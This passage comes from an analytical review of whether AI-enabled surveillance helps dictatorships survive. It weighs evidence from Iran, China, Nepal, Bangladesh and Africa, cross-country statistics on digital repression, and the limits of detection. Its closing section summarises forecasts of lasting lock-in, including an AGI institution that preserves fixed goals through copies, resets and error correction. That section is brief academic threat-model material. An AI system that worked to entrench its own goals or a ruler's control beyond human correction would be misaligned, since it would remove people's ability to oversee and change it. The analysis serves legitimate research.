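They write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". This is best read as a high estimate, because estimates differ widely and independent observers could not work freely during the killing. The conclusion about surveillance doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a government that could have prevented the uprising by identifying its organizers would have had little reason to shoot even a tenth as many people.

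The government also shut down the internet, which makes it harder for protesters to coordinate and for news of killings to spread. A shutdown also interferes with the government's own surveillance, since police can't monitor posts people can't publish. A government that orders one apparently considers it more important to stop people communicating than to learn what they are saying. The shutdown and the shootings happened together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to ending the uprising.

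Iran is weaker evidence about surveillance AI in general. The cameras Anastasopoulos and Lian described were meant to enforce a dress code, so it isn't surprising that they didn't prevent a national uprising. The security agencies had other tools, including the Arman files on individual opponents, but the files Anthropic described covered a small part of the population. The case does show that a government with AI cameras can still need soldiers.

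### Bangladesh and Nepal

Two governments in South Asia did fall. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country in August 2024 after weeks of protest, and Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned in September 2025. Feldstein and Joshi attribute both outcomes to young protesters who used smartphones and social media to mobilize anger about nepotism and self-dealing.

Whether these cases were defeats for surveillance AI depends on how much of it the governments had and whether they used it against the protesters. Feldstein and Joshi don't measure either of these things in the two countries. If the police had few working systems, the cases are weak evidence of what would have happened with many.

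Both governments certainly used cruder digital repression. Bangladesh cut off the internet during the protests, and Nepal banned most of the major social media platforms shortly before its prime minister fell. Nepal's ban helped provoke the protests there because it affected millions of people who had not been involved in politics. Targeted surveillance would have been less likely to provoke them.

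Nepal is also a poor test because it was an electoral democracy, so its prime minister's resignation was not the collapse of a dictatorship. Bangladesh is more relevant because Hasina had grown more autocratic over her 15 years in power.

### Protests that never happened

Case studies are useful for showing how repression works. The Glukhin files show that officers found a protest online and then used facial recognition to find the protester, which a count of contracts could not reveal. The leaks from Xinjiang show that officials detained people whose names were on lists. A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. The White Paper protests, for example, show that surveillance AI does not make mass protest impossible.

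Recent uprisings can't show how often surveillance works, because observers don't see the protests it prevents. Suppose ten protest movements would begin in a country without surveillance, and surveillance stops eight of them. Observers see two uprisings, and surveillance failed to prevent either. If it had stopped none, they would see ten uprisings, and the failure rate among them would still be 100%.

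Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in their examples from Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, AI made people adapt their resistance but did not end it. That may be accurate for those places, but it can't be a general finding about AI, because a place would only be worth discussing as an example if people there had resisted.

Places can be quiet for reasons other than digital surveillance. Xinjiang has had so many police, checkpoints and camps that we can't tell from its lack of open protest what its surveillance data platform achieved.

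Counting preventive detentions doesn't solve the problem, because the 141 detentions in Moscow don't equal the number of people kept from protesting. Some of those detained had no plans to protest, and others may have persuaded friends to stay at home after their release.

A better approach is to compare places with different levels of surveillance where something else made protest likely. Beraja and colleagues used the weather this way. The White Paper protests offer a similar opportunity, because people in many Chinese cities had endured long lockdowns and heard the same news within a few days. If cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests than equally restricted cities with less, that would be evidence that surveillance prevented some protests. Researchers would need to allow for differences in size, wealth and the number of students, and to use protest counts that censors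 had not distorted. The comparison would also test whether facial recognition still works when a whole country is angry about the same thing, which the studies of local unrest could not do.

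## Whether digital repression makes regimes last longer

Nobody has shown that digital repression makes dictatorships last longer. The main statistical study found that dictatorships that used more of it fell somewhat less often, but that a dictatorship did not clearly become safer after increasing it. No published study seems to have tested whether AI keeps regimes in power. A substantial effect could still exist, since so few dictatorships fall in a decade that a statistical test would probably miss it.

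### What the cross-country data measure

Most studies that compare countries measure digital repression with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys experts on each country's politics. According to the project's *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), usually five or more experts, most of them citizens or residents of the country, answer each question about a country for every year since 2000. On internet shutdowns, for example, 4 means the government never or almost never shuts down access, and 0 means it does so regularly. A statistical model combines the answers and places every country on a common scale, where zero is roughly the average for all countries and years.

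Only one question is about how much surveillance the government carries out, and it concerns political content on social media. No question covers street cameras, facial recognition or AI, so a government could install facial recognition throughout its capital without changing its score.

The experts also have to judge things that governments hide. Frantz and colleagues compared V-Dem's ratings of internet shutdowns with two datasets that count individual shutdowns. The correlations were only 0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This may be partly because the datasets include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate the country as a whole. But the two datasets hardly agreed with each other either, so it isn't clear which measure is best.

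The experts' answers to different questions about the same country, however, agree very closely. This may be because governments that use one digital tool tend to use them all. Experts may also form a general impression of how repressive a government is and answer every question accordingly, in which case the ratings partly measure the government's reputation.

The AI and Big Data Global Surveillance Index, which Feldstein (2021) introduced in *The Rise of Digital Repression*, comes closer to measuring AI. It tracks the spread of technologies such as facial recognition and predictive policing, but not how well they work or how often the police use them. Feldstein told Olvera that security agencies often fail to share data with one another, which makes it hard to judge how their AI performs.

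Researchers also need to know when regimes fell. The Autocratic Regimes Data Set, by Barbara Geddes, Wright and Frantz, records when each dictatorship since 1946 began and ended. It defines a regime by its ruling group, not its leader, so it counts Cuba as having had the same regime since 1959, even though Fidel Castro handed power to his brother. A regime can also end without democracy replacing it, as in Kyrgyzstan, where one dictatorship fell in 2005 and the next lasted until 2010.

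The dataset counts a regime that nearly fell as a survivor, just like one that nobody challenged. The dataset also includes a country only after it has become a dictatorship, so a study of these regimes can't detect AI helping an elected leader become a dictator. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter most in such cases, because a government can now buy surveillance that China took decades to build.

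### Protest

Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from six V-Dem ratings, which cover censorship, monitoring and shutdowns of social media, filtering and shutdowns of the internet, and the use of state-controlled social media platforms. They used each year's index to predict the next year's protests against 88 regimes in 75 countries between 2001 and 2017, adjusting for factors including population, the time since the last protest and the government's technical capacity.

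In an average year, 58% of the regimes faced at least one protest of 50 or more people. When a regime's digital repression rose by one unit, which is slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest fell by four to six percentage points.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. A simpler model with fixed effects for each regime and year gives a reduction of 35 points, and one that mostly compares regimes with one another gives 13. The four-to-six-point estimate comes from a machine-learning method that tends to pull estimates towards zero, which may explain part of the difference.

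It is also hard to separate the effects of digital repression from those of everything else a government does at the same time. In Cambodia, for example, people protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafes in one province and created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used force against the protesters, which may have deterred people more than the loss of Facebook did.

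Internet access affects protest even without repression. Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød studied cities in 61 countries between 2005 and 2012. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, they found that protests were less common where more people were online, but that once a protest had started, the internet helped sustain it and made it more likely to spread elsewhere. Kris Ruijgrok, using national data from more than 130 countries between 1990 and 2013, found instead that wider internet access led to more protests.

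If Weidmann and Rød are right, a regime can face fewer protests and still be at greater risk. Suppose the internet reduces the number of protests in a country from ten a year to six but doubles the chance that each one spreads nationwide. The expected number of nationwide protests, the kind most likely to bring down a government, then rises by 20%.

### Violence

Dictatorships seem to use digital repression alongside violence rather than in place of it. Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings also increased. A rise in digital repression predicted a rise in violence the following year, but not the other way around. They conclude that digital tools make violence more useful by helping governments find their opponents. In Egypt, for example, the government secretly installed software on dissidents' phones, and reports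 linked the operation to at least 33 arrests.

This agrees with Xu's finding that Chinese counties with new surveillance cameras detained more activists. But the order of events doesn't prove that the censorship caused the arrests. A government planning a crackdown might censor the internet first and then make arrests it would have made anyway.

In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) studied how these tools work together in Syria's civil war. She used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of government killings into targeted and untargeted. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people had better internet access than where they had little or none. She argues that the government could learn whom to target by watching people communicate online, and lost that information when it cut them off. According to the Social Science Research Council, she makes a similar argument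 in a later book, which adds evidence from Iran and a worldwide comparison of internet outages.

The Syrian government chose where to cut off the internet, and it might have chosen places it was about to bombard. The bombing could also destroy cables and phone masts. In either case, the lack of internet would be a sign of indiscriminate violence, not a cause of it.

Gohdes's work also reveals a problem with the index that Frantz and colleagues use. The index adds together internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, although a shutdown makes monitoring harder. A government that monitors everyone could get the same score as one that disconnects everyone, even if only one of these policies helps a government stay in power.

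Syria's government survived more than 13 years of uprising and war with extensive military help from Russia and Iran, then fell within two weeks to a rebel offensive in late 2024. Online surveillance may have helped the government find activists, but it offered little protection against an army.

### Regime survival

Protests have become a more common cause of regime failure. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. Elections ended about as many as protests, often after protests had forced the government to hold them.

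To test whether digital repression prevents collapse, Frantz and colleagues studied 82 regimes in 70 countries between 2001 and 2017, for a total of 929 regime-years (one regime observed for one year). They did not count the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as collapses, since neither regime fell to domestic opponents. That left 35 collapses, 26 of which led to democracy. The regime failure rate, or the chance that an autocratic regime loses power in a given year, was therefore 3.8%.

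The first analysis compared regimes with one another. A regime with one unit more digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.2 percentage points lower. That would be a reduction of nearly a third, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper's table marks the estimate as statistically significant while the text describes it as insignificant, and other statistical methods showed no significant difference.

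Strong states may also be better at both digital repression and survival. In the same model, each additional unit of technical capacity, such as the ability to filter the internet, was associated with a risk 2 points lower, a larger difference than for digital repression itself. The model adjusts for technical capacity, but not directly for whether a government pays its soldiers on time, which a government that can filter the whole internet can probably also do.

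The second comparison avoids some of this problem by testing whether a regime became safer when its own digital repression increased. The annual risk fell by only 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 1.2 points to an increase of about 0.4. Digital repression might therefore cut the risk by up to 30% or raise it by up to 10%. Another method showed an increase in risk, which was also not statistically significant.

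Frantz and colleagues also point out that dictatorships last longer in the digital age. The typical dictatorship had ruled for about a decade in the period from 1946 to 2000, and for almost 25 years in the period since. This is poor evidence that digital tools prolong regimes, because a regime that was 25 years old in 2005 had spent most of that time without them.

### Why an effect is hard to see

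Suppose there are 90 dictatorships and half of them use surveillance AI heavily. Without it, each has a 3.8% chance of collapsing in any year, and a new dictatorship replaces each one that falls. With it, the risk is 20% lower. After ten years, the expected numbers are:

| | Annual risk | Collapses in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 dictatorships without heavy use of AI | 3.8% | 17.1 |
| 45 dictatorships with heavy use of AI | 3.04% | 13.7 |

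The difference amounts to between three and four collapses. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more, in either direction, more than half the time. A study of this size would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and researchers would need about 200 years of data to raise that chance to 80%. Even if AI halved the risk, a ten-year study would miss the effect more than half the time.

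These 900 regime-years are close to the 929 that Frantz and colleagues had. Their data are even less informative in one way, because real regimes don't always fall independently. The Arab Spring brought down the governments of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya within months of one another, so those collapses provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would.

The paper says that its comparison between regimes would probably become significant if the sample were twice as large and the pattern stayed the same. This is too optimistic because it assumes that doubling the sample would halve the margin of error, which actually takes four times as much data. For one of the paper's main models to reach significance, the sample would have to be about 3.4 times as large.

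Digital repression may also affect survival much less than it affects protest. If it reduces the chance of a protest from 58% to 53%, protest becomes about 9% less likely. Suppose it also prevents 9% of the collapses that protests cause. Those are 23% of all collapses, so the total would fall by only about 2%, and the annual risk of collapse would go from 3.8% to 3.7%. With the largest estimate for protest, a reduction of 35 points, the total would fall by about 14%. The true effect could be greater if digital repression is especially good at stopping the few protests that threaten a regime, but the protests in Iran and China described in the previous section give some reason to doubt that.

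### Studies closer to AI

The closest thing to a survival study about AI is a conference paper, *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026). It uses Feldstein's AI index to study 65 dictatorships between 2000 and 2023, with fixed effects for regimes and years. After a regime adopted AI surveillance, its elites tended to be more united and its leader more dominant. The ruling party's local branches were stronger, the ruling coalition was smaller, and opposition parties had fewer seats in parliament.

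Martínez Pérez argues that elites talk to one another less when they know the ruler is watching them, which makes it harder for them to organize against him. If so, AI could help prevent coups, an effect that studies of street protest would miss. But a ruler who is already concentrating power may buy surveillance as part of the same plan, which would make its effect hard to separate from that of his other measures.

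The effect on regime survival could be positive or negative. United elites and strong local branches should help a regime last, but personal dictatorships have usually been shorter-lived than party-run ones, partly because they often have no agreed way to replace the leader. The study does not test whether regimes that adopted AI fell less often.

There is better evidence that imported technology increases digital repression. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* examined 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It used countries that received no project to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the project. In dictatorships, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20% to 25% of the usual gap between dictatorships and democracies, and arrests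 for online content rose by about 10% of that gap. The study found no clear effect in democracies.

These outcomes are also V-Dem ratings, so experts might have assumed that a country doing business with China had become more repressive. Carter and Carter checked this by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, which had no such effect on the ratings. They also got similar results with ratings from Freedom House, an American research organization. Their study is fairly good evidence that the equipment mattered. But communications projects made up about 90% of the total value, and many of these built ordinary phone and internet networks, so we can learn little about AI from the results. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a thesis on Chinese surveillance exports and protest, argues that researchers have greatly overstated how far China exports digital repression.

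More repression doesn't necessarily keep a regime in power longer, and the theory connecting the two is still incomplete. *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, by Félix, Duarte and colleagues, describes existing ideas about AI and the longevity of dictatorships as scattered and proposes its own framework. The earlier comparison of countries that imported Chinese surveillance AI looked at changes of regime but had too few cases to settle the question.

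### Where African governments put cameras

Where a government puts its cameras can suggest what it wants them for. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* describes a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network. The study found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million in Nigeria. The governments said they needed the equipment to fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that it reduced crime. According to Bencherif, cameras were concentrated in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organize, where people had protested and where the press had caused trouble for the government.

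This suggests a political motive, but some of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Parties, newspapers and protesters tend to choose the centres of large cities, which also have the most traffic, shops and theft. A stronger test would compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and traffic but different levels of support for the opposition. If the opposition neighbourhoods still had more cameras, politics would be the more likely reason.

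Bencherif goes further and argues that protests often fail to form because people know the state can identify them. That may be true, but a map of cameras can't show that it is, or that the governments will last longer as a result. Some may also lose power in ways that cameras can do little to prevent. Nigeria's voters removed a sitting president in 2015, and soldiers have overthrown several other African governments since 2020.

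### Carnegie's 2026 figures

In a September 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein and Joshi report that digital repression is spreading. The number of countries scoring above the mean level rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, and the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. They write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the increase.

The increase of 0.04 is small. In the similar index that Frantz and colleagues built, the average dictatorship scored 1.3 units higher than the average democracy. If the two scales are comparable, this increase is about 3% of that gap. V-Dem's scores are also uncertain, and can shift slightly between releases as experts join or leave and the model runs again.

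The number of countries above the mean is a poor measure of how much repression there is. If Feldstein and Joshi used each year's mean, every country's score could rise by the same amount without changing the number. If they used a fixed mean, five countries could have crossed it with tiny increases.

Feldstein and Joshi don't test whether AI caused the rise. Their figures probably come from an updated version of the index that Feldstein (2026) published as *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*. The index combines eight V-Dem ratings, covering censorship, shutdowns, social media monitoring, arrests for online political content and false information spread by governments and parties. None of these ratings measures AI. AI might have made some of these practices cheaper, but a government can jail a blogger or switch off the internet without it.

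Other events could explain much of the increase. Feldstein and Joshi's examples include Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, and Russia, which invaded Ukraine a year later. Both governments would probably have cracked down on the internet even without AI. To find out what AI added, researchers would need to check whether digital repression rose faster in countries that adopted a lot of AI than in similar countries that adopted little. They could detect an effect on repression much sooner than an effect on survival, because experts rate every country every year, while only about one dictatorship in 26 falls each year.

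## Where detection stops short of control

A government can know who its opponents are and still fail to control them. Critics of the idea that AI entrenches dictatorship give three reasons: surveillance systems flag too many harmless people, they can't make arrests, and they may mislead the ruler who relies on them. Better AI could greatly reduce the first problem and part of the second, but it would probably help least with the third.

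### False alarms

Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a risk score above which it flags a person. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (harmless people flagged as threats), while raising it causes the system to miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that no future system will escape it, because real threats are so rare.

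They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 1% of the other 999,990 people, or roughly 10,000. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be a threat. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

Processing power can't make threats more common, but it may make the system more accurate, and that changes the result a great deal:

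| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

At 99.999% accuracy, the system wrongly flags one harmless person in 100,000, and real threats are equally rare. The police would have 20 people to investigate, which would take a few days.

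The table assumes a single scan. A system that scored everyone daily at 99.999% accuracy would produce about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, though some would concern the same people. But the police don't need to catch every threat. "Accuracy" combines the share of threats that the system catches with the share of harmless people that it clears. With a high threshold for flagging someone, the system might catch only four of the ten threats while flagging very few harmless people, and arresting four organizers could be enough to stop a protest.

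How much trouble a false alarm causes the police also depends on how they respond. Interrogating 10,000 people takes a lot of officers' time and angers many families, whereas stopping them from travelling for a weekend, as officials in Henan did with health codes, takes almost no work.

Some governments seem to care little about false positives. In Xinjiang, officials sent most of the people on one weekly police list to camps. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) describes Chinese systems that search texts, payments, DNA swabs and even water use for suspicious people. Police can then detain these people for crimes they haven't committed. The police may never learn how many of their alarms were false, because people in detention cannot show that they would have done nothing.

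Police can also search a smaller group. Suppose they keep a list of 1,000 people who have petitioned or protested before, and eight of the ten threats are on it. At 99% accuracy, the system flags about eight threats and ten harmless people. Searching the list can't find the two threats who aren't on it, but it is still far more useful than scanning the whole city.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect, but they consider judging which unknown people are risky a different kind of task. One reason is that mistaken identifications are easier to correct than mistaken judgments of risk. If a metro camera mistakes a commuter for a wanted activist, an officer can check her passport in a minute, but no document shows whether she will organize a protest next month.

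One objection to expecting better accuracy is that people adapt. Once the police rely on certain keywords, routes or contacts, opponents of the regime avoid them, and a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. The data are also unreliable, since officials may hide or exaggerate threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Companies that sell the systems also have reasons to overstate how well they work.

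The argument from adaptation is better than the arithmetic because it explains why accuracy might stay low. But adaptation also hampers the opposition. An organizer who leaves her phone at home and stops meeting other activists is harder to detect, but she also has a harder time organizing.

Prediction is also limited because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet, a point Anastasopoulos and Lian don't stress. According to Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, the largest protests of November 2022 took place in Shanghai, after a fire killed ten people more than 3,000 kilometres away in Urumqi. A month earlier, many of the protesters could not have said that they would protest, and no data about them would have included the fire.

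Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite a Chinese rule from March 2022 as a sign that the state constantly adjusts its tolerance for error. The rule requires large internet platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms and report changes. But these algorithms mostly determine what users see, so the rule gives little evidence of how police decide whom to suspect.

### Who makes the arrest

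Even a government that could identify every opponent would still need people to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives dictators unprecedented powers of surveillance but leaves them dependent on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's rulers, for example, had AI cameras but still needed men willing to shoot.

How serious this is depends on the type of repression. A police chief can arrest one organizer at home with a few willing officers he chooses, but he needs thousands to clear 100,000 people from a square, and some of those officers may have friends in the crowd. Surveillance that finds organizers early therefore reduces the number of people whose loyalty the ruler needs, but if a crowd forms anyway, he needs his soldiers as much as before.

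Some punishments can be enforced without anyone confronting the person punished. China's court blacklist, for example, stops people from buying plane tickets. Weber expects AI agents, meaning software that makes and carries out decisions, to extend this. An agent could cancel a dissident's travel bookings, or block payments for transport from her phone while still letting her buy food. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as its first two cities. However, Weber's account of such a system confining and re-educating protesters is hypothetical. Blocking someone's tickets also does little to stop her from walking to a protest in her own city.

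Robots could eventually do more. Police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025, as part of a network that includes drones and driverless cars. But when Weber wrote, Chinese police robots could only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people. The police described them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and they were not allowed to arrest anyone.

### Fewer recruits, many informants

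AI may already be replacing some police officers. After Chinese police bought facial recognition, their hiring fell and there was a shift towards desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues interpret these changes as software taking over some of the work of patrols while creating more work for people who analyse its output.

A fall in police hiring may slow the force's growth without shrinking it. Departments that had just bought software may also have had less money for staff. And the figures leave out the neighbourhood workers and informants who do much of China's surveillance.

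Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more than cameras or AI to help Beijing suppress dissent. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits Guo's finding that unrest was less likely where there were more neighbourhood agents, though not where there were more cameras. Police also visit Tibetans, Uyghurs and known dissidents in person, which Weber and Pei both consider the most effective form of intimidation.

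Officials assign grid workers to small cells of a community, according to Deng, Demes and Chen in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*. Each cell has a supervisor, a police officer and several assistants, who report to a command centre that can send reinforcements. A district of Beijing first tried this "grid management" in 2004, and by the end of 2016, 93% of China's communities had adopted it.

Grid staff also recruit volunteers. In Beijing's Changping District, they signed up hundreds of couriers, who deliver to residents' doors every day. The national plan for 2016 to 2020 aimed to register 13% of residents as volunteers, though not all of them would have been watching their neighbours.

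These people use digital tools themselves. A smartphone lets a grid worker report faster, but someone still has to notice that a neighbour has visitors from out of town. Language models can take over some of this work when people talk online, but it would be harder to replace an informant who hears what people say over dinner. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, a recorded conversation, the political scientist Molly Roberts suggests that AI may reduce a government's reliance on human watchers, who have incentives of their own.

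### Watching the officials

AI could also make the enforcers more obedient. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. A ruler could then find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale. If Nagawa is right, the disobedience that Lian describes will become more dangerous to attempt.

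China's Zero Trust system looked for corrupt officials by comparing records from more than 150 government databases, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026). Chen reports in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it operated in only 30 counties and cities. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. A ruler needs officials to accept and operate the system that watches them, and in this case they had enough collective influence to resist.

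The central government kept pursuing the idea. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, a China Daily report by Yang (2026), describes a January 2026 statement in which the party's anti-corruption authorities promised more digital supervision of officials. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* gives an example from Zhejiang province, where investigators had too many public tenders to check by hand. AI flagged possible misconduct in several of them, and in January 2025 the investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator who had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes.

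These examples concern corruption, which is easier to detect than disloyalty because it leaves a record of payments and contracts. An officer who lets a protester escape leaves no such record. Software might still flag that he makes far fewer arrests than his colleagues, so it could help against shirking. It could also discourage plots, as Martínez Pérez argues.

Monitoring is less useful against an open mutiny, because the ruler can see it without AI. If a battalion refuses to fire, he needs another that will obey.

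A ruler could instead replace his subordinates with AI, but Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier, thinks this would make him dependent on the engineers who run the systems. The ruler can't judge their technical work, and they could delay an alert or switch off a camera feed during a coup. Gunitsky points to Russia, where IT specialists fled in 2022 and the government responded by deferring tech workers' conscription, subsidizing their mortgages and exempting their companies from taxes. This shows that skilled engineers have bargaining power, although Russia also needed them for its banks and factories. Nobody seems to have documented engineers using surveillance systems to betray a ruler.

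Most dictatorships can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so they may depend on foreigners too. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for all its customers until the end of the month. A government can avoid the risk of being cut off by running an open model on its own computers, as Mali does for its surveillance platform, but it still needs people who can maintain the system.

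### Bad news that never arrives

A dictator who punishes people for bringing bad news will hear less of it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning could make him even more misinformed. Suppose police train a model on their arrest records to find likely dissidents. The model directs them to the same groups they used to arrest, and the new arrests then seem to confirm its predictions. People harmed by a biased system have some chance of getting it corrected in a democracy, but in a dictatorship complaining is dangerous, and the officials in charge may share the system's biases.

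The historical cases that Farrell and colleagues use are mostly about officials rather than algorithms. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities didn't use it. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm, and until important political meetings had ended, they kept announcing that there were no new cases.

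Something similar happened in Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a success for AI and big data. Some officials moved people from village homes into city apartments to improve the statistics, and Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign. These cases show that data systems are of limited use when officials control what goes into them, but not that machine learning makes rulers more deluded.

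Surveillance reports are distorted in the same way. According to Deng and colleagues, grid staff may exaggerate or invent minor problems, such as dirty restaurants, to take credit for solving them. They may also leave serious protests out of their reports to avoid punishment.

Suppose one district has ten protests and reports two of them, along with 30 invented hygiene problems that it claims to have solved. Another district has four protests and reports them all. A model trained on these reports will rate the second district as more restless and the first as better run. A more powerful model would rate them the same way unless it had another source of information about the eight unreported protests.

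Cameras could be that source. Weber writes that China's leaders want to see events directly instead of through reports that pass through layers of officials. The authorities have begun to link data across provinces in the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, which together have 283 million people. A mayor can leave a riot out of a report much more easily than he can hide it from a camera that Beijing can watch. This is a serious answer to Farrell and colleagues, at least for events in the street.

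Surveillance is less useful for learning people's opinions, because a camera shows that a crowd has gathered but not how many people at home agree with it. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them carrying Chinese flags. The authorities had weeks of footage and were still shocked, according to Weber. They couldn't tell from pictures of cheerful students on bicycles what the students might do next.

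Extensive surveillance could also expose China's leaders to blame that they have long let citizens place on local officials. Weber points out that if people believe Beijing can see what happens in their town, they may ask why it does nothing about their problems.

Bad information clearly makes dictators govern worse, but it is much less clear that it shortens their rule. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression protects a dictator for the moment but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. Farrell and colleagues also attribute the invasion of Ukraine to bad information, and expect such mistakes to lead eventually to unrest. But Vladimir Putin has stayed in power for more than four years since the invasion.

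### What better AI could change

False alarms should become less of a problem as AI improves, especially when police are looking for known people or particular kinds of text. Researchers could test whether AI can also predict who will protest by comparing a list of suspects that police made before an unexpected protest with the people who organized it. If the system had flagged 1% of the city's residents but 30% of the organizers, it would have done 30 times better than chance. The researchers would have to identify the organizers without using the list, or the test would be circular. They would probably also need a leak like the ones from Xinjiang to get the list.

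AI could also reduce governments' reliance on human enforcers. To show this, the total number of police, assistants, grid workers and informants would have to fall in places that adopted AI, without an increase in protest. A drop in police recruitment alone would not be enough, and the figures available so far don't cover all these groups. Showing that AI reduces this reliance during mass uprisings would take stronger evidence, such as a government using machines to keep control of its capital after many of its soldiers had refused to fight.

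More data may help somewhat with the ruler's information problem. Feldstein suggests that governments could make up for censorship at home by training models on posts from X or Facebook, where people write more freely. Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, doubts that more data, better algorithms or more computing power would be enough. Posts from foreign platforms could teach a censor's model to recognize a new joke about the leader, but they would reveal little about what someone in Chengdu who is afraid to speak openly thinks of him.

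To test whether cameras let Beijing bypass its officials, researchers could compare leaked internal reports of unrest with independent counts of protests. If cameras do have this effect, the gap between the two should shrink first in the provinces that send their data directly to the capital. A better understanding of public opinion would be harder to observe. Beijing eased its covid restrictions in 2022 only after people protested, so one sign of improvement would be that it more often abandoned unpopular policies before protests began.

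## What the findings imply for forecasts of lasting AI-backed dictatorship

Most forecasts of lasting AI-backed dictatorship concern AI that could replace soldiers, police and officials. The studies of digital repression cover much weaker tools, which help those people do their jobs. The size of the effects they find therefore can't prove or refute the forecasts. The studies can still show which of the forecasters' assumptions have some support, and how far present effects fall short of locking a dictatorship in place.

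### What the forecasters wrote

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He used "totalitarian" to mean a government that tries to remake human nature through an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the economy.

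Caplan thought better surveillance would help a totalitarian government root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". Stalin and Mao faced no serious threat from below, even while millions starved. Their systems softened after they died because their successors did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, and could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan therefore worried more about technology that solves the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the party or medicine that stops a leader from ageing. He worried most about world government, which would leave no free countries for comparison.

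His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease over the 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality matters much less. The estimate is 3% if parents are free to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. In a 2008 post on his Econlib blog, he wrote that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

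Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives AI a much larger role. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would store its goals in digital minds, keep copies in many places and use error correction to stop the copies from changing. AI systems would do all its essential work. If a system might have drifted from the original goals, the institution could reset it to an earlier version or put the decision to a vote among many copies. The paper claims that this is feasible but says little about how likely it is. The goals could also be benign, such as preserving democratic voting.

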